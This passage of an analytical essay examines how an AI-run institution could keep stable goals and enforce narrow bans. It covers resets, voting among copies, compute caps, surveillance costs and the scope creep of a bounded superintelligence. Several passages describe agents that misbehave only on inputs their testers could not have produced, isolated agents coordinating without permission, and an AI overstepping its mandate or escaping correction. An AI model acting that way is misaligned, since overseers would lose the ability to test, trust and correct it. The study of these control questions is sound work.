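The paper links to a calculation that uses roughly the failure rate of ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day. If a computer keeps five copies of every bit and resets them daily to the majority value, an error survives only if at least three copies of the same bit fail on the same day. For a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes), the chance of one such error in a billion years is about 0.01 per cent. Keeping five copies at each of five sites, to guard against local disasters as well, would take 25 times the original space, which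 is a lot for a whole civilisation's records but very little for the few files that specify its goals.

Computers can also repeat each step of a calculation on different hardware and pass on the most common result. But these methods only ensure that a program runs correctly, and an agent's goals could change even when its program does. To act competently, the agent has to learn about the world. If its values are mixed up with the rest of its knowledge, as human values seem to be, learning might alter them.

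Finnveden and colleagues think AI values might drift less than human ones. People's goals change with hunger, age and social pressure, presumably because this was useful to their ancestors. Developers who understood how training forms an AI's goals could reduce such changes in AI. They also propose several ways for an institution to stay stable even if the values of some of its agents drift.

The simplest safeguard is to reset agents to a tested state. For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system and tell it only what it needs to judge the case. A one-sided summary might mislead this copy, so the institution could start many copies, give them the arguments in different orders, and let them discuss their conclusions. If the answer depended on the order, the institution would know that something was wrong with the process.

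Some work takes too long for frequent resets. An AI doing research might have to spend months on one topic. Copies of that AI that had spent much less time on the topic could check each new design before anyone used it. They might not follow every step, but they could block anything catastrophic. If they could read the first AI's internal computations, they might notice that its goals had changed without hearing the argument that had changed them.

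An agent could still plan to misbehave only in a situation its testers couldn't simulate. It might wait until it saw the factors of a very large number, which are easy to check but extremely hard to find. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising an agent whenever it receives an input that it could know its testers had never produced. They acknowledge that if the agents could suffer, some of these methods might be seriously morally wrong.

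They admit that even with all these methods they can't identify and exclude every source of drift.

### Whether copies make the same mistakes

Their last method is a majority vote among many agents with slightly different backgrounds. If the agents' errors are independent, the majority is very unlikely to be wrong. Suppose 101 copies judge a case and each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. A wrong majority needs at least 51 wrong copies. The chance that 51 particular copies are all wrong is 0.01 to the power of 51, or 10⁻¹⁰². There are about 2 × 10²⁹ ways to choose 51 copies from 101, and the other 50 would all be right about 60 per cent of the time, so the chance of a wrong majority is about 10⁻⁷³. An institution that made a billion such decisions every second for a trillion years would almost certainly never get one wrong.

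Now suppose that all 101 copies share a flaw that leads them to the wrong answer in 0.1 per cent of cases. Each copy is ten times as reliable as before, but voting doesn't help, because the copies are always right or wrong together. If the institution made a thousand important decisions a year, it would get about one wrong.

A partly shared flaw can be almost as bad as a fully shared one. Voting helps only while each copy is more likely to be right than wrong about the case in question. If a clever but mistaken argument had a 40 per cent chance of fooling each copy independently, the majority would be wrong about 2 per cent of the time, but raising that chance to 60 per cent would make the majority wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

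Copies of one system probably don't err independently on hard questions. They have the same weights and so the same blind spots, which may persist even when a case is presented to them in different ways. *AGI and Lock-in* argues for independent errors only in the case of small hardware faults, and recommends voting only against drift that is effectively random. The paper's other checks would catch some shared flaws, but mostly those that make copies disagree. Suppose an institution's goal is to preserve democracy, and someone argues that a perfect simulation of the voters would make elections unnecessary. If every copy accepted the argument regardless of the order in which it heard the evidence, the checks would not detect a problem.

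Using several differently designed systems would help, though training them on the same data might give them the same weaknesses. Copies must also stay separate until they have voted. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in August 2026 METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that many supposedly isolated agents had coordinated without permission. An institution that counted such agents' votes as independent would be overconfident in the result.

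### Single points of failure, colonies and aliens

A central interpreter of the institution's goals would help prevent the factions that the *Palladium* essay predicts, but if it went wrong, every agent would go wrong with it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest using several interpreters that would settle their disagreements before anyone acted on their conclusion. This would work better if the interpreters were not all copies of one system.

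Hanson sees the same danger in global governance generally. He thinks it could increase the risk of "global suicide" and of a totalitarian regime that nobody could remove. If a singleton made a fatal mistake, such as installing a faulty update in all its agents, there might be nobody left to learn from it.

An institution that only wanted to survive the end of the Earth could settle a few nearby solar systems and communicate with a delay of a few years, but one that spread across many galaxies could not keep in touch with all its colonies. Finnveden and colleagues think each colony could set out with the same stable values and a fixed procedure for settling differences if two of them ever met.

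Ruling a galaxy needs far more reliable agents than ruling one planet does. The Milky Way contains at least 100 billion stars. With one colony at each and a one-in-a-million chance that any given colony's values would drift, about 100,000 colonies would drift. Nobody could outvote or reset a colony that was too far away. Hanson has also described a future in which colonies vary and the fastest-spreading ones take most of the territory. In that future, a few drifted colonies might matter a great deal if their new values made them expand faster.

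Alien civilisations are the main outside threat that an institution could not remove in advance, since they might already be stronger when the two met. Hanson expects Earth to face rival aliens in roughly a billion years, and concludes that "forever just isn't at issue here". Finnveden and colleagues also think first contact is probably billions of years away. They add that in about 150 billion years, space may have expanded so much that travellers could reach only a few dozen nearby galaxies. An institution that controlled all of those by then would never meet an outsider again. Hanson's objection to "forever" is fair, but a regime that lasted a billion years would be permanent for everyone who lived under it.

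### What it would cost to avoid drift

An institution can also avoid drift by refusing to learn. If some argument reliably made its agents disagree or doubt their goals, it could have simpler AI systems detect the argument and keep it away from the others. When a decision required the argument, it could choose an option that was certainly safe but not the best. It could also stop investigating philosophy and even new technology. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, partly because it could do so even if it stagnated completely. They are less sure about a trillion years, but think that is probably possible too if no aliens interfere.

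A narrow regime could stop its own agents from studying philosophy, but the society it governed would keep inventing things. If the regime tested its judge in 2100 and restarted the same version in 3100 to decide whether a new machine was a forbidden weapon, the judge would first have to learn a thousand years of physics and engineering, and perhaps how the meanings of words like "weapon" and "person" had changed. It would then know more than the tested version, so the test would be weaker evidence of how it would behave. The regime could retest it after each stage of learning, but it would have to keep doing so for as long as society kept changing.

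The narrow regime would have fewer decisions to get right, though. A program with few functions has fewer parts that can become entangled, and Hanson asks whether keeping global governance simple and modular would be enough to stop it rotting. One of his readers suggested that a lasting world government would deal with threats to the whole planet, guarantee human rights, and leave almost everything else to others. People living under a narrow regime might also invent defences that the regime would not have thought of.

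A total regime could prevent the changes that make adaptation necessary. In Karnofsky's extreme example, digital people live in a virtual environment that resets itself whenever some key feature changes, and whoever controls the server can see and control everything about them. But if a total regime allowed innovation, it would have to keep adapting its farms, schools, factories and courts all at once, and would probably decay faster than a narrow one.

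Stagnation could also endanger a regime, because one that banned philosophy would be less likely to discover a flaw that all its agents shared. Finnveden and colleagues also speculate that institutions willing to think freely about ethics might end up behaving in much the same way, whatever values they started with. If so, only a regime that kept refusing to think freely about ethics could preserve very unusual values.

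Halting technological progress could threaten a regime's survival, depending on when progress stopped. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an AI civilisation with nuclear power or a large store of energy could live through the years of darkness that might follow an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption. But complex life on Earth will probably die out in 1 to 2 billion years as the Sun changes, and the Sun will probably consume the planet in 7 to 8 billion. A regime that froze technology before it could settle other solar systems would eventually die with the Earth, and one that froze its weapons might lose to aliens that had kept improving theirs.

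A narrow regime could instead wait until it was able to leave and freeze technology then. Or it could wait for technological maturity, the point at which people have invented all the major technologies. After that, it would no longer have to keep up with new inventions, so it would need to adapt much less than it had when its agents were most likely to drift.

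## How much monitoring it takes to block rival AI and mass-casualty weapons

Even a regime whose goals never drifted would have to find forbidden weapons and AI systems before anyone used them. How closely it would have to watch people depends largely on how many could do enormous damage. Inspectors could concentrate on a few governments and companies if only those had the means, but if almost anyone did, a regime with hardly any rules might still have to watch everyone.

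### Bostrom's four types of vulnerability

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back after drawing it.

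The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom calls the present state of the world the "semi-anarchic default condition". It lacks the policing and global governance to guard against a black ball, and its people have a wide range of motives. A few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

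He divides the possible vulnerabilities into four types.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Whom a regime would have to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs that anyone could make from household materials | Anyone who could get the materials, possibly everyone |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to use destructive weapons | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate | Governments and their arsenals |
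| 2b | Very many people gain by doing slight damage, and it adds up to a disaster | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Polluters, usually after the event |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden flaw that causes a catastrophic accident | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Nobody in particular, since no one intends any harm |

Whether a weapon creates a type 1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to make and how much harm it does. Bostrom imagines a world in which five moderately skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a disease that killed billions, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

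He treats a race to build superintelligence as type 2a, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. A regime could monitor a handful of developers fairly easily. But if small groups could build such a system with ordinary equipment, the problem would become type 1. The number of people the regime had to monitor would therefore depend on how much computing power the system required.

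### Why a few dangerous people would be enough

Bostrom considers four responses to a black ball: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals far more effectively, and governing states far more effectively.

Bostrom thinks halting all invention would itself be a catastrophe, because it would mean permanent stagnation. But he favours giving up some particularly dangerous lines of research and developing protective technologies first. The EA Forum post *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* includes the objection that it isn't clear we must assume technological development will continue. A singleton might be able to slow that development, but it would have to control research, which goes well beyond a narrow mandate.

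Changing many would-be attackers' motives could still leave enough of them to cause devastation. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city whatever the punishment, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. His threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of the population, or 1.2 billion people. Reaching it would take about 1,200 successful attacks if each killed a million people, or twelve if each killed 100 million. Cutting the number of willing attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 would leave more than enough in either case.

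Bostrom guesses that halving the residual would reduce the risk from type 1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows beforehand how many attackers a new weapon would require. Suppose the number is equally likely to fall in any of the four tenfold ranges between 1 and 10,000. Halving the residual helps only if the number lies between the residual's old size and its new one. The chance of that is log₁₀ 2 divided by 4, or about 7.5 per cent.

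On the same numbers, if all 8,000 people tried and each could kill a million, the police would have to stop about 85 per cent of them. If each could kill 100 million, the police would have to stop more than 99.8 per cent, and if one success could kill everyone, they would have to stop every one of them. The threat of prison would do little to deter these people, because they would accept being caught.

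The EA Forum post also objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is true, but the argument requires only a few. The objection is stronger if those few usually lack the skill. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Nielsen (2025) gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training. Its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons and killed dozens of people, far fewer than they had hoped. Nielsen worries that a superintelligence would increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence".

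Policing everywhere would also require authority over states. If a single release of a disease could kill billions, Bostrom argues, the world could not accept even one country that failed to control its citizens, including one that refused because its constitution protected their privacy. He compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates. A minimal singleton would leave most matters to national governments but would have to overrule them on this kind of policing.

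His argument supports the ability to suppress acts that nearly everyone opposes and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation, not a world government with general powers. States could still disagree about everything else. He says that, so far as this argument goes, it would be enough if one superpower could impose a solution on the rest of the world in a dire emergency. This is close to a minimal singleton, though it might need cameras in every home.

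A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, another EA Forum post, complains that critics often misread Bostrom as saying that mass surveillance is necessary now. According to the commenter, Bostrom says it would be necessary if someone discovered a way for one malicious person to cause a pandemic that killed billions. The claim is indeed conditional, but Bostrom makes a similar one about any weapon that individuals could easily make from widely available materials.

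### What it would cost to watch everyone

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after a prison design in which one guard can see into every cell. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to a computer network. AI software flags suspicious behaviour to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate parts of the body, and other people and AI systems check that the officers don't abuse their position. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough other sensors.

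He calculates that if this cost about $140 a person each year, the whole world could have it for less than 1 per cent of global output. He thinks it might save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. But the $140 figure only illustrates what the world could afford, and he does not estimate when the price would fall that far.

A human-level AI watcher for every person would cost far more, about $700 trillion a year at the 2022 prices in *AGI and Lock-in*. If world output is $110 trillion a year, one per cent of it is $1.1 trillion, or $137.50 a person, almost the same as Bostrom's figure. The price would have to fall about 640-fold to reach that level.

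If computing gets cheaper by a factor of *r* each decade, a 640-fold fall in its price takes 10 × ln 640 / ln *r* years. At the slow end of the historical range, where *r* is 6, constant watching would become affordable after 36 years, around 2058. At the fast end, where *r* is 300, it would take just over 11 years, until about 2033. If prices have kept to these rates, an hour of computing that cost $10 in 2022 now costs between $1 and $5, and between 7 and 32 years remain.

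Economic growth would bring the date closer. If world output doubled, prices would need to fall only 320-fold, which would save about four years at the slow rate and one at the fast rate. But Finnveden and colleagues note that current chip designs are approaching physical limits, and that in 2022 the world had enough chips to run only a few million such watchers. Running eight billion would have taken more than a thousand times as many chips.

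A regime could probably manage with much less than this. At the 2022 price, $137.50 buys nearly 14 hours of human-level attention a year, or a little over two minutes a day. If cheap software could reliably pick out the two minutes that mattered, the regime could already afford the attention, though it would still have to pay for the sensors and the software. But a careful plotter would try to look ordinary during those minutes.

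The software would also accuse innocent people. If there were 8,000 plotters among eight billion people, and it wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag eight million innocent people, or a thousand for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. Even then, the software could wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000. He also mentions a milder version, in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would have to wear the tags. The software would then flag fewer innocent people, but the regime would have to know whom to put on the list.

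Waiting until the danger was obvious would be risky. Bostrom thinks a reliable monitoring system would take many years to build, whereas a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. One alternative is to build the system early and use little of it until an emergency. People would then have more privacy from day to day, but the regime could take it away at any time.

### How the threat from rival AI differs from the threat from weapons

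A rival AI is dangerous to a regime if it is strong compared with the regime's systems. A system that could have taken over the world in one decade might be no threat in the next if the regime's systems had improved enough. A regime that keeps improving its systems can therefore keep raising the limit on how strong other AIs may be. Neyman relies on this when he has his watchman improve itself so that countries can have better AI.

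A weapon that kills millions of people is different because it kills as many under a strong regime as under a weak one. Any regime that protects people therefore has to forbid it, however powerful the regime becomes.

The two threats overlap because an AI system far too weak to challenge the regime might still help someone make such a weapon. Nielsen thinks the main danger of superintelligence is the power it would provide, whether humans or the machine itself used that power. A superintelligence could quickly uncover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple ways to cause immense destruction that people might otherwise have taken centuries to find. He thinks most debate misses this because people ask whether the machine would escape human control, and those who find that implausible conclude that there is little danger.

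Suppose a regime is safe from rival AI as long as private systems stay within a tenth of its own capability, *R*. If private systems would make mass killing easy at capability *W*, the safe limit on them is the smaller of *R*/10 and *W*. Let *W* be 50. When *R* is 100, the limit is 10, set by the threat from rivals. When *R* reaches 1,000, a private system at 100 would not threaten the regime's control, but the limit would be 50 because of the risk of mass killing. Improving the regime's own AI further would not by itself raise the limit.

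But it could raise *W*. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that whether something can start a pandemic depends partly on the world it enters, including people's immune responses to it. Faster outbreak detection, better vaccines and cleaner indoor air would all make a disease less dangerous. Bostrom says a vulnerability closes when protection becomes affordable, but he thinks no protection may exist for some weapons, possibly including nuclear ones.

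Or the regime could allow stronger systems that refuse to help with weapons. Nielsen doubts that this would work if people had their own copies. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made a published model much more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic agent. The regime could instead keep the strongest models on its own computers and let people use them remotely. It would then know a great deal about what everyone asked, and it might have to monitor people through those questions even if it put no cameras in their homes.

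Cheaper computing would also help less with monitoring AI systems than with monitoring people. As computing becomes cheaper, an AI watcher costs less compared with the person it watches. But if the regime has to assign an equally capable watcher to each private AI agent, the watcher and the agent become cheaper together, and half of the computing power in use always goes to watching. Even one watcher for every ten agents would take an eleventh of it. This might give the regime a reason to limit the number of private agents.

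### Limits on computing power

If dangerous AI could be built only with large numbers of specialised chips, a regime could monitor computers much more easily than people. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes monitoring of this kind, run by governments and later by international agreement. Aguirre hopes to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until humanity as a whole decides it is safe, and he does not want a singleton.

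Under Aguirre's proposal, companies would measure and report all the computing they used to train and run AI systems, and governments would need technical ways to verify the reports. The law would set hard caps on computing for both training and operation, so that no system became too powerful or ran too fast. Security features in the chips could enforce these caps, much as phones have security built into their hardware. Aguirre thinks this is practical because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

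Such a regime would have to monitor chip factories and data centres, but not private homes. This is difficult because the same amount of computing tends to produce better AI each year, as researchers find more efficient methods. Suppose training runs may use at most 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic in AI training). If efficiency gains cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, a capability that first required the full 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 1/243 as much after five years. If the factor is six, it would need only 1/7,776 as much.

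The table converts these limits into numbers of chips, assuming that each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, uses 40 per cent of this capacity in training, and draws a kilowatt, including its share of the cooling. One chip then does about 10²¹ operations in a month.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Limit after five years that stops the same capability | Chips to reach it in one month | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
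| None | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | About 480,000 | 480 megawatts |
| 3 times | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 2,000 | 2 megawatts |
| 6 times | 6 × 10²² FLOP | About 60 | 60 kilowatts |

A site with 480,000 chips would need about as much electricity as a medium-sized power station produces, so it would be very hard to hide. Two thousand chips would fit in an ordinary industrial building. Sixty chips would fit in eight servers and use about as much power as one fast charger for electric cars. Someone willing to wait a year would need only five or six chips.

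The limit has to fall like this only if the regime wants to hold capability at a fixed level. If it is worried only about rivals, and its own systems benefit from the same gains in efficiency, it can leave the limit at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and let everyone's AI improve. A regime that has frozen its own AI to keep it loyal would have to keep lowering the limit, and could end up inspecting small businesses and homes. A regime that improves its own systems would still have to lower the limit to block AI that would help people kill millions.

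The gains might slow under a cap on computing. If researchers need large experiments to find better methods, the cap would also hold back the discoveries that undermine it. If they can find better methods with a few chips or by thinking, the regime would also have to restrict research and publication, which would make it much broader.

Chip-based controls also have gaps. A government can require new chips to report how their owners use them, but the ones already in use would need other monitoring until they wore out or became obsolete. Limits on large training runs also stop working for a model once its developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then copy them. The regime would therefore have to test models before publication. If it first saw a dangerous capability in the best private models, it would have until comparable models were published to prepare.

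### Whether the danger is real

Nielsen's "Friendly World Hypothesis", a rough opposite of Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis, is the claim that people are extremely unlikely to discover anything that would make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without strong policing or global governance. He says he implicitly believed this for most of his life but now takes the vulnerable world seriously, and he treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range. Someone near the friendly end can reasonably support a regime that inspects a few weapons sites and data centres, while someone near the vulnerable end may think such a regime would fail.

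Nielsen has two reasons not to rely on intuition. First, in 1945 Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Second, a danger can be invisible to people who don't yet understand the science. Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire. Once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could start a fire that consumed everything on the surface.

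Nielsen thinks such things could be easy even though none has happened by accident, because random natural processes have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, whereas people who understand a subject can search for a particular result.

These arguments show that a black ball is possible, but not that one is likely. The only direct evidence here about whether AI is making mass destruction easier comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on tasks that together modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of the time, without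 the usual safety filters.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference small enough to be chance. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The people with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

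This is some evidence that practical skill was still a serious obstacle in 2025. If it still is, a regime could concentrate its monitoring on trained people, laboratories and their suppliers, and leave most others alone. Bostrom recommends starting with such partial measures, including background checks in certain laboratories and closer tracking of materials and equipment. He warns that they protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a time.

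But the trial doesn't justify much confidence. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that about 19 per cent of participants would succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, and they warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The models they used are now more than a year old.

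### What findings would settle the question

A larger trial with current models would most directly test how much AI helps novices. If the true success rates were 5 per cent without AI and 10 per cent with it, researchers would need more than 400 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They should also measure how hard the equipment and materials are to obtain. If AI made little difference, or if people depended on a few suppliers, the regime could limit its monitoring to laboratories and suppliers. If many novices succeeded with materials that are easy to buy, the case for monitoring everyone would be much stronger.

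For rival AI, the main unknown is whether the computing needed to build a dangerous system will keep falling, and whether there is a minimum. Researchers could measure how much of the recent efficiency gains came from large experiments, and test whether small teams can repeat those gains with few chips. Governments could test verification by having one team hide a training run while another tries to find it. If inspectors reliably found runs using 2,000 chips but missed those using 60, governments would know roughly how many years they had before a limit on capability became unenforceable.

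A regime would also need to know how accurate its surveillance was. A trial with actors posing as plotters could show how often the software missed them and how many innocent people it flagged. The trial would reveal less about real plotters, who would know more about the system and have more reason to deceive it.

The hardest question to settle is whether a black ball exists, since failing to find one would prove little and finding one would create the danger. Nielsen admits that, as a scientist, he is strongly tempted to prove that such recipes exist, but he thinks scientists should resist the temptation. Researchers can sometimes recognise a danger before they reach it, though. Several scientists whose work was leading towards mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules, recently published a warning about them in *Science* and publicly gave up the work.

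## Whether a limited mandate would stay limited

A regime that could find a hidden laboratory or an illegal training run could use the same sensors and force to collect taxes or arrest its critics. If an authority's powers are likely to grow beyond its original mandate, a process called scope creep, people who agree to a narrow regime may unknowingly be agreeing to a much broader one.

### Rost's bounded superintelligence

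*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), a paper from April 2026, sets out the problem in detail. Tony Rost, who runs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI, describes an arrangement he calls "bounded superintelligent authority". It has five defining conditions:

1. An AI system far more capable than any human or human institution, across many of the subjects that governments deal with, has a defined role within a system of several levels of government.
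2. A constitution limits its authority to a particular area, such as watching for existential risks or checking that countries comply with a treaty.
3. National, regional and local governments keep full authority over everything else.
4. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the AI's role.
5. They must also reauthorise it at regular intervals.

Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to fulfil its mandate, so his objections apply even if researchers have largely solved alignment. He doesn't claim that anyone could or should build such a system.

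This would not be a singleton as long as people could really dissolve it, because the highest authority would still be human. If they couldn't, the AI would be a minimal singleton that kept to its constitution only because it wanted to. Rost worries that people would lose this power gradually, without ever deciding to give it up.

He judges the arrangement by six tests taken from political theory and AI safety research. He thinks a proposal that fails any of them is inadequate, though he admits that no existing institution passes them all perfectly.

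| Test | What it asks | Existing case Rost examines | Result for bounded superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens understand and accept the reasons for its decisions? | A program that helps judges in Wisconsin to sentence offenders | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can people see what it does, question it and punish it? | Central banks | Fails for now; technical progress might help |
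| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | The Roman dictatorship; modern emergency powers | Unsolved; depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power over them? | The European Commission | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what lower levels of government cannot, and does anything stop it from doing more? | The European Union's procedure for objecting to new laws | Fails; better institutions might help |
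| Resilience | Would the rest of government keep working if it broke down? | Financial regulation after the 2008 crisis | Fails; better institutions might help |

The Wisconsin case shows why Rost thinks some failures need new theory. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court let judges use a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes, as long as the judges received warnings about its hidden workings. The developer kept the method secret, but people could have understood it if they had seen it, whereas they might not understand a superintelligence's reasoning even if they could see all of it. Rost thinks no existing theory explains how a ruler could justify itself to people in that position. He accepts that the problem would become a technical one if better tools made the reasoning understandable.

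### How a mandate could grow

A limited mandate can expand even if the AI doesn't seek more power. Suppose an AI has the job of preventing pandemics and does it so well that parliaments ask it to run vaccination programmes, and later hospitals. Each request might be sensible and go through the normal constitutional process, but after enough of them governments would have little left to decide. Rost's answer is constitutional rigidity, meaning rules that make such transfers difficult even when a majority wants them.

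A crisis could widen the mandate faster. If the banking system were collapsing and the AI could save it, many people would want the AI to act even without authority, and they would probably approve afterwards if it succeeded. Rost wants governments to decide beforehand what the AI may do in an emergency.

Unclear boundaries could have the same effect without any crisis. An AI that guards against engineered diseases might conclude that it needs a say in farming, air travel and the teaching of biology, since all of these affect how diseases start or spread. Rost thinks an AI that was good at finding such connections would have a constant incentive to expand its mandate for the sake of coordination. He thinks an independent body should decide where the boundary lies.

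These pressures would all operate at once, and subsidiarity, the usual principle for resisting them, would be little help. It holds that a higher level of government should act only where lower levels can't do the job effectively, and a superintelligence could meet that condition for almost any job. The remaining reason to refuse to expand the AI's mandate is that communities may value governing themselves even when they do it worse. The AI's better performance can't refute that reason, but somebody would still have to enforce the refusal.

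### Why the checks would fail together

Central banks are independent of elected politicians but still answer to them. They publish minutes, their leaders testify to legislatures, and politicians choose who runs them. These checks can make up for one another's weaknesses, so a bank that explained itself badly might still lose its governor if inflation rose too high.

Rost argues that the checks on a central bank work separately only because legislators, with help from their own economists, can judge how well the bank is doing. Overseers who could not judge a superintelligence would not understand its published reasons, could not evaluate its testimony, and would not know when to punish it. The tests for legitimacy and non-domination depend on the same ability, so he expects an arrangement to fail them together, and checks that fail together are little better than a single check.

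But overseers can notice some violations without following a superintelligence's reasoning. Legislators could see, for example, that it had started collecting taxes. Judging whether it has exceeded its mandate may often be easier than judging whether its decisions are wise, and this is probably the best reason to think that people could enforce a limit on scope. Oversight would work less well against subtle overreach, such as influencing an election, or when the AI claimed that some unusual action was necessary to stop a threat that nobody else could detect.

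Rost classes scope limits as "design-tractable", meaning that the problem would arise in any version of the arrangement but better institutions might solve it without new political theory. Courts already enforce written limits on public bodies, and they could do the same here. However, a court would have to assess the AI's claim that an action fell within its mandate, and then make the AI obey the ruling. Rost acknowledges that this leads back to corrigibility, which he considers unsolved. His label therefore seems right only if people can still correct the AI, because otherwise even a well-written boundary would depend on the AI's willingness to respect it.

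Rost's tests come from democratic and republican theory, which already requires that citizens can understand and challenge those who rule them. He therefore considers the objection that his argument is circular, since he defines superintelligence as something people can't understand and then finds that it fails the tests. He replies that the tests give varied results for existing institutions. Central banks largely pass on accountability, for example, while the sentencing program partly fails on legitimacy. He also says it is better to state the theory's commitments openly and ask, for each failure, whether the arrangement or the theory is at fault.

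The varied results don't fully answer the objection, because all these institutions have overseers who could in principle understand them. The verdict on legitimacy and non-domination does seem to follow almost directly from the definitions. But scope creep is a prediction about what parliaments, courts and AI systems would do, and someone who rejected republican theory could still test it. So the charge of circularity barely weakens this part of his case.

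### What the precedents show

Rome's dictators held full authority in an emergency, but for no more than six months and only to preserve the existing constitution. According to tradition, Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned immediately. Rost thinks the office worked because a dictator was not vastly more capable than other Romans, belonged to a society that expected him to step down, and would have suffered politically if he hadn't. The office's later history fits this explanation. Sulla became dictator without a time limit in 82 BC and Caesar for life in 44 BC, and both commanded armies that their opponents could not defeat.

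Modern emergency powers are the best evidence that crises widen mandates. Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben, who argues that such powers became a normal way of governing during the twentieth century. He also cites John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, who think governments have stronger mechanisms for granting these powers than for ending them. But some emergency measures do end. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939, at the start of the Second World War, and abolished them in 1952. This was possible because voters could remove the government that wanted to keep them.

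Central banks look like a success for limited mandates, because legislators can change a bank's instructions and occasionally do. But their work has still grown. In 2014 the European Central Bank began supervising the euro area's largest banks, a task governments gave it by law after the financial crisis. This combined two of Rost's routes, a crisis and a voluntary transfer. However, the task was closely related to the bank's existing work, and governments have not since asked it to run unrelated services such as hospitals, so one transfer doesn't always lead to another.

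The European Union has a formal procedure for resisting this kind of growth. National parliaments have eight weeks to object to a proposed law on the grounds that its subject should be left to member states. If the objections amount to at least a third of the votes allocated to parliaments, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, must review the proposal and can then keep, amend or withdraw it.

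Parliaments first reached this threshold in 2012, when twelve objected to Monti II, a proposal about the right to take collective action, such as strikes. The Commission withdrew it, but said the reason was a lack of support among national governments, not the parliaments' subsidiarity objections. The legal scholars Federico Fabbrini and Katarzyna Granat argue that most of the objections were about whether the proposal was good policy.

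Monti II is therefore a weak example of a boundary rule working. The proposal failed because the Commission needed the support of governments that could refuse it, while the procedure alone would have let the Commission go ahead. Someone designing a narrow AI regime could therefore require explicit consent for any new power, so that an expansion would fail if nobody acted. But the AI would still have to respect the lack of consent.

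Rost chose these cases to illustrate his tests, so they are poor evidence of how often limited mandates grow. Also, none involves a ruler without rivals.

### Whether an AI would want to expand

All of these precedents involve people, who may gain pay, status or security when their organisation grows. An AI need not want any of these things, and Bostrom warned against assuming that a singleton would share a bureaucracy's tendency to expand. If an AI's only goal were to enforce a short list of bans, it could turn down extra work even if many parliaments offered it.

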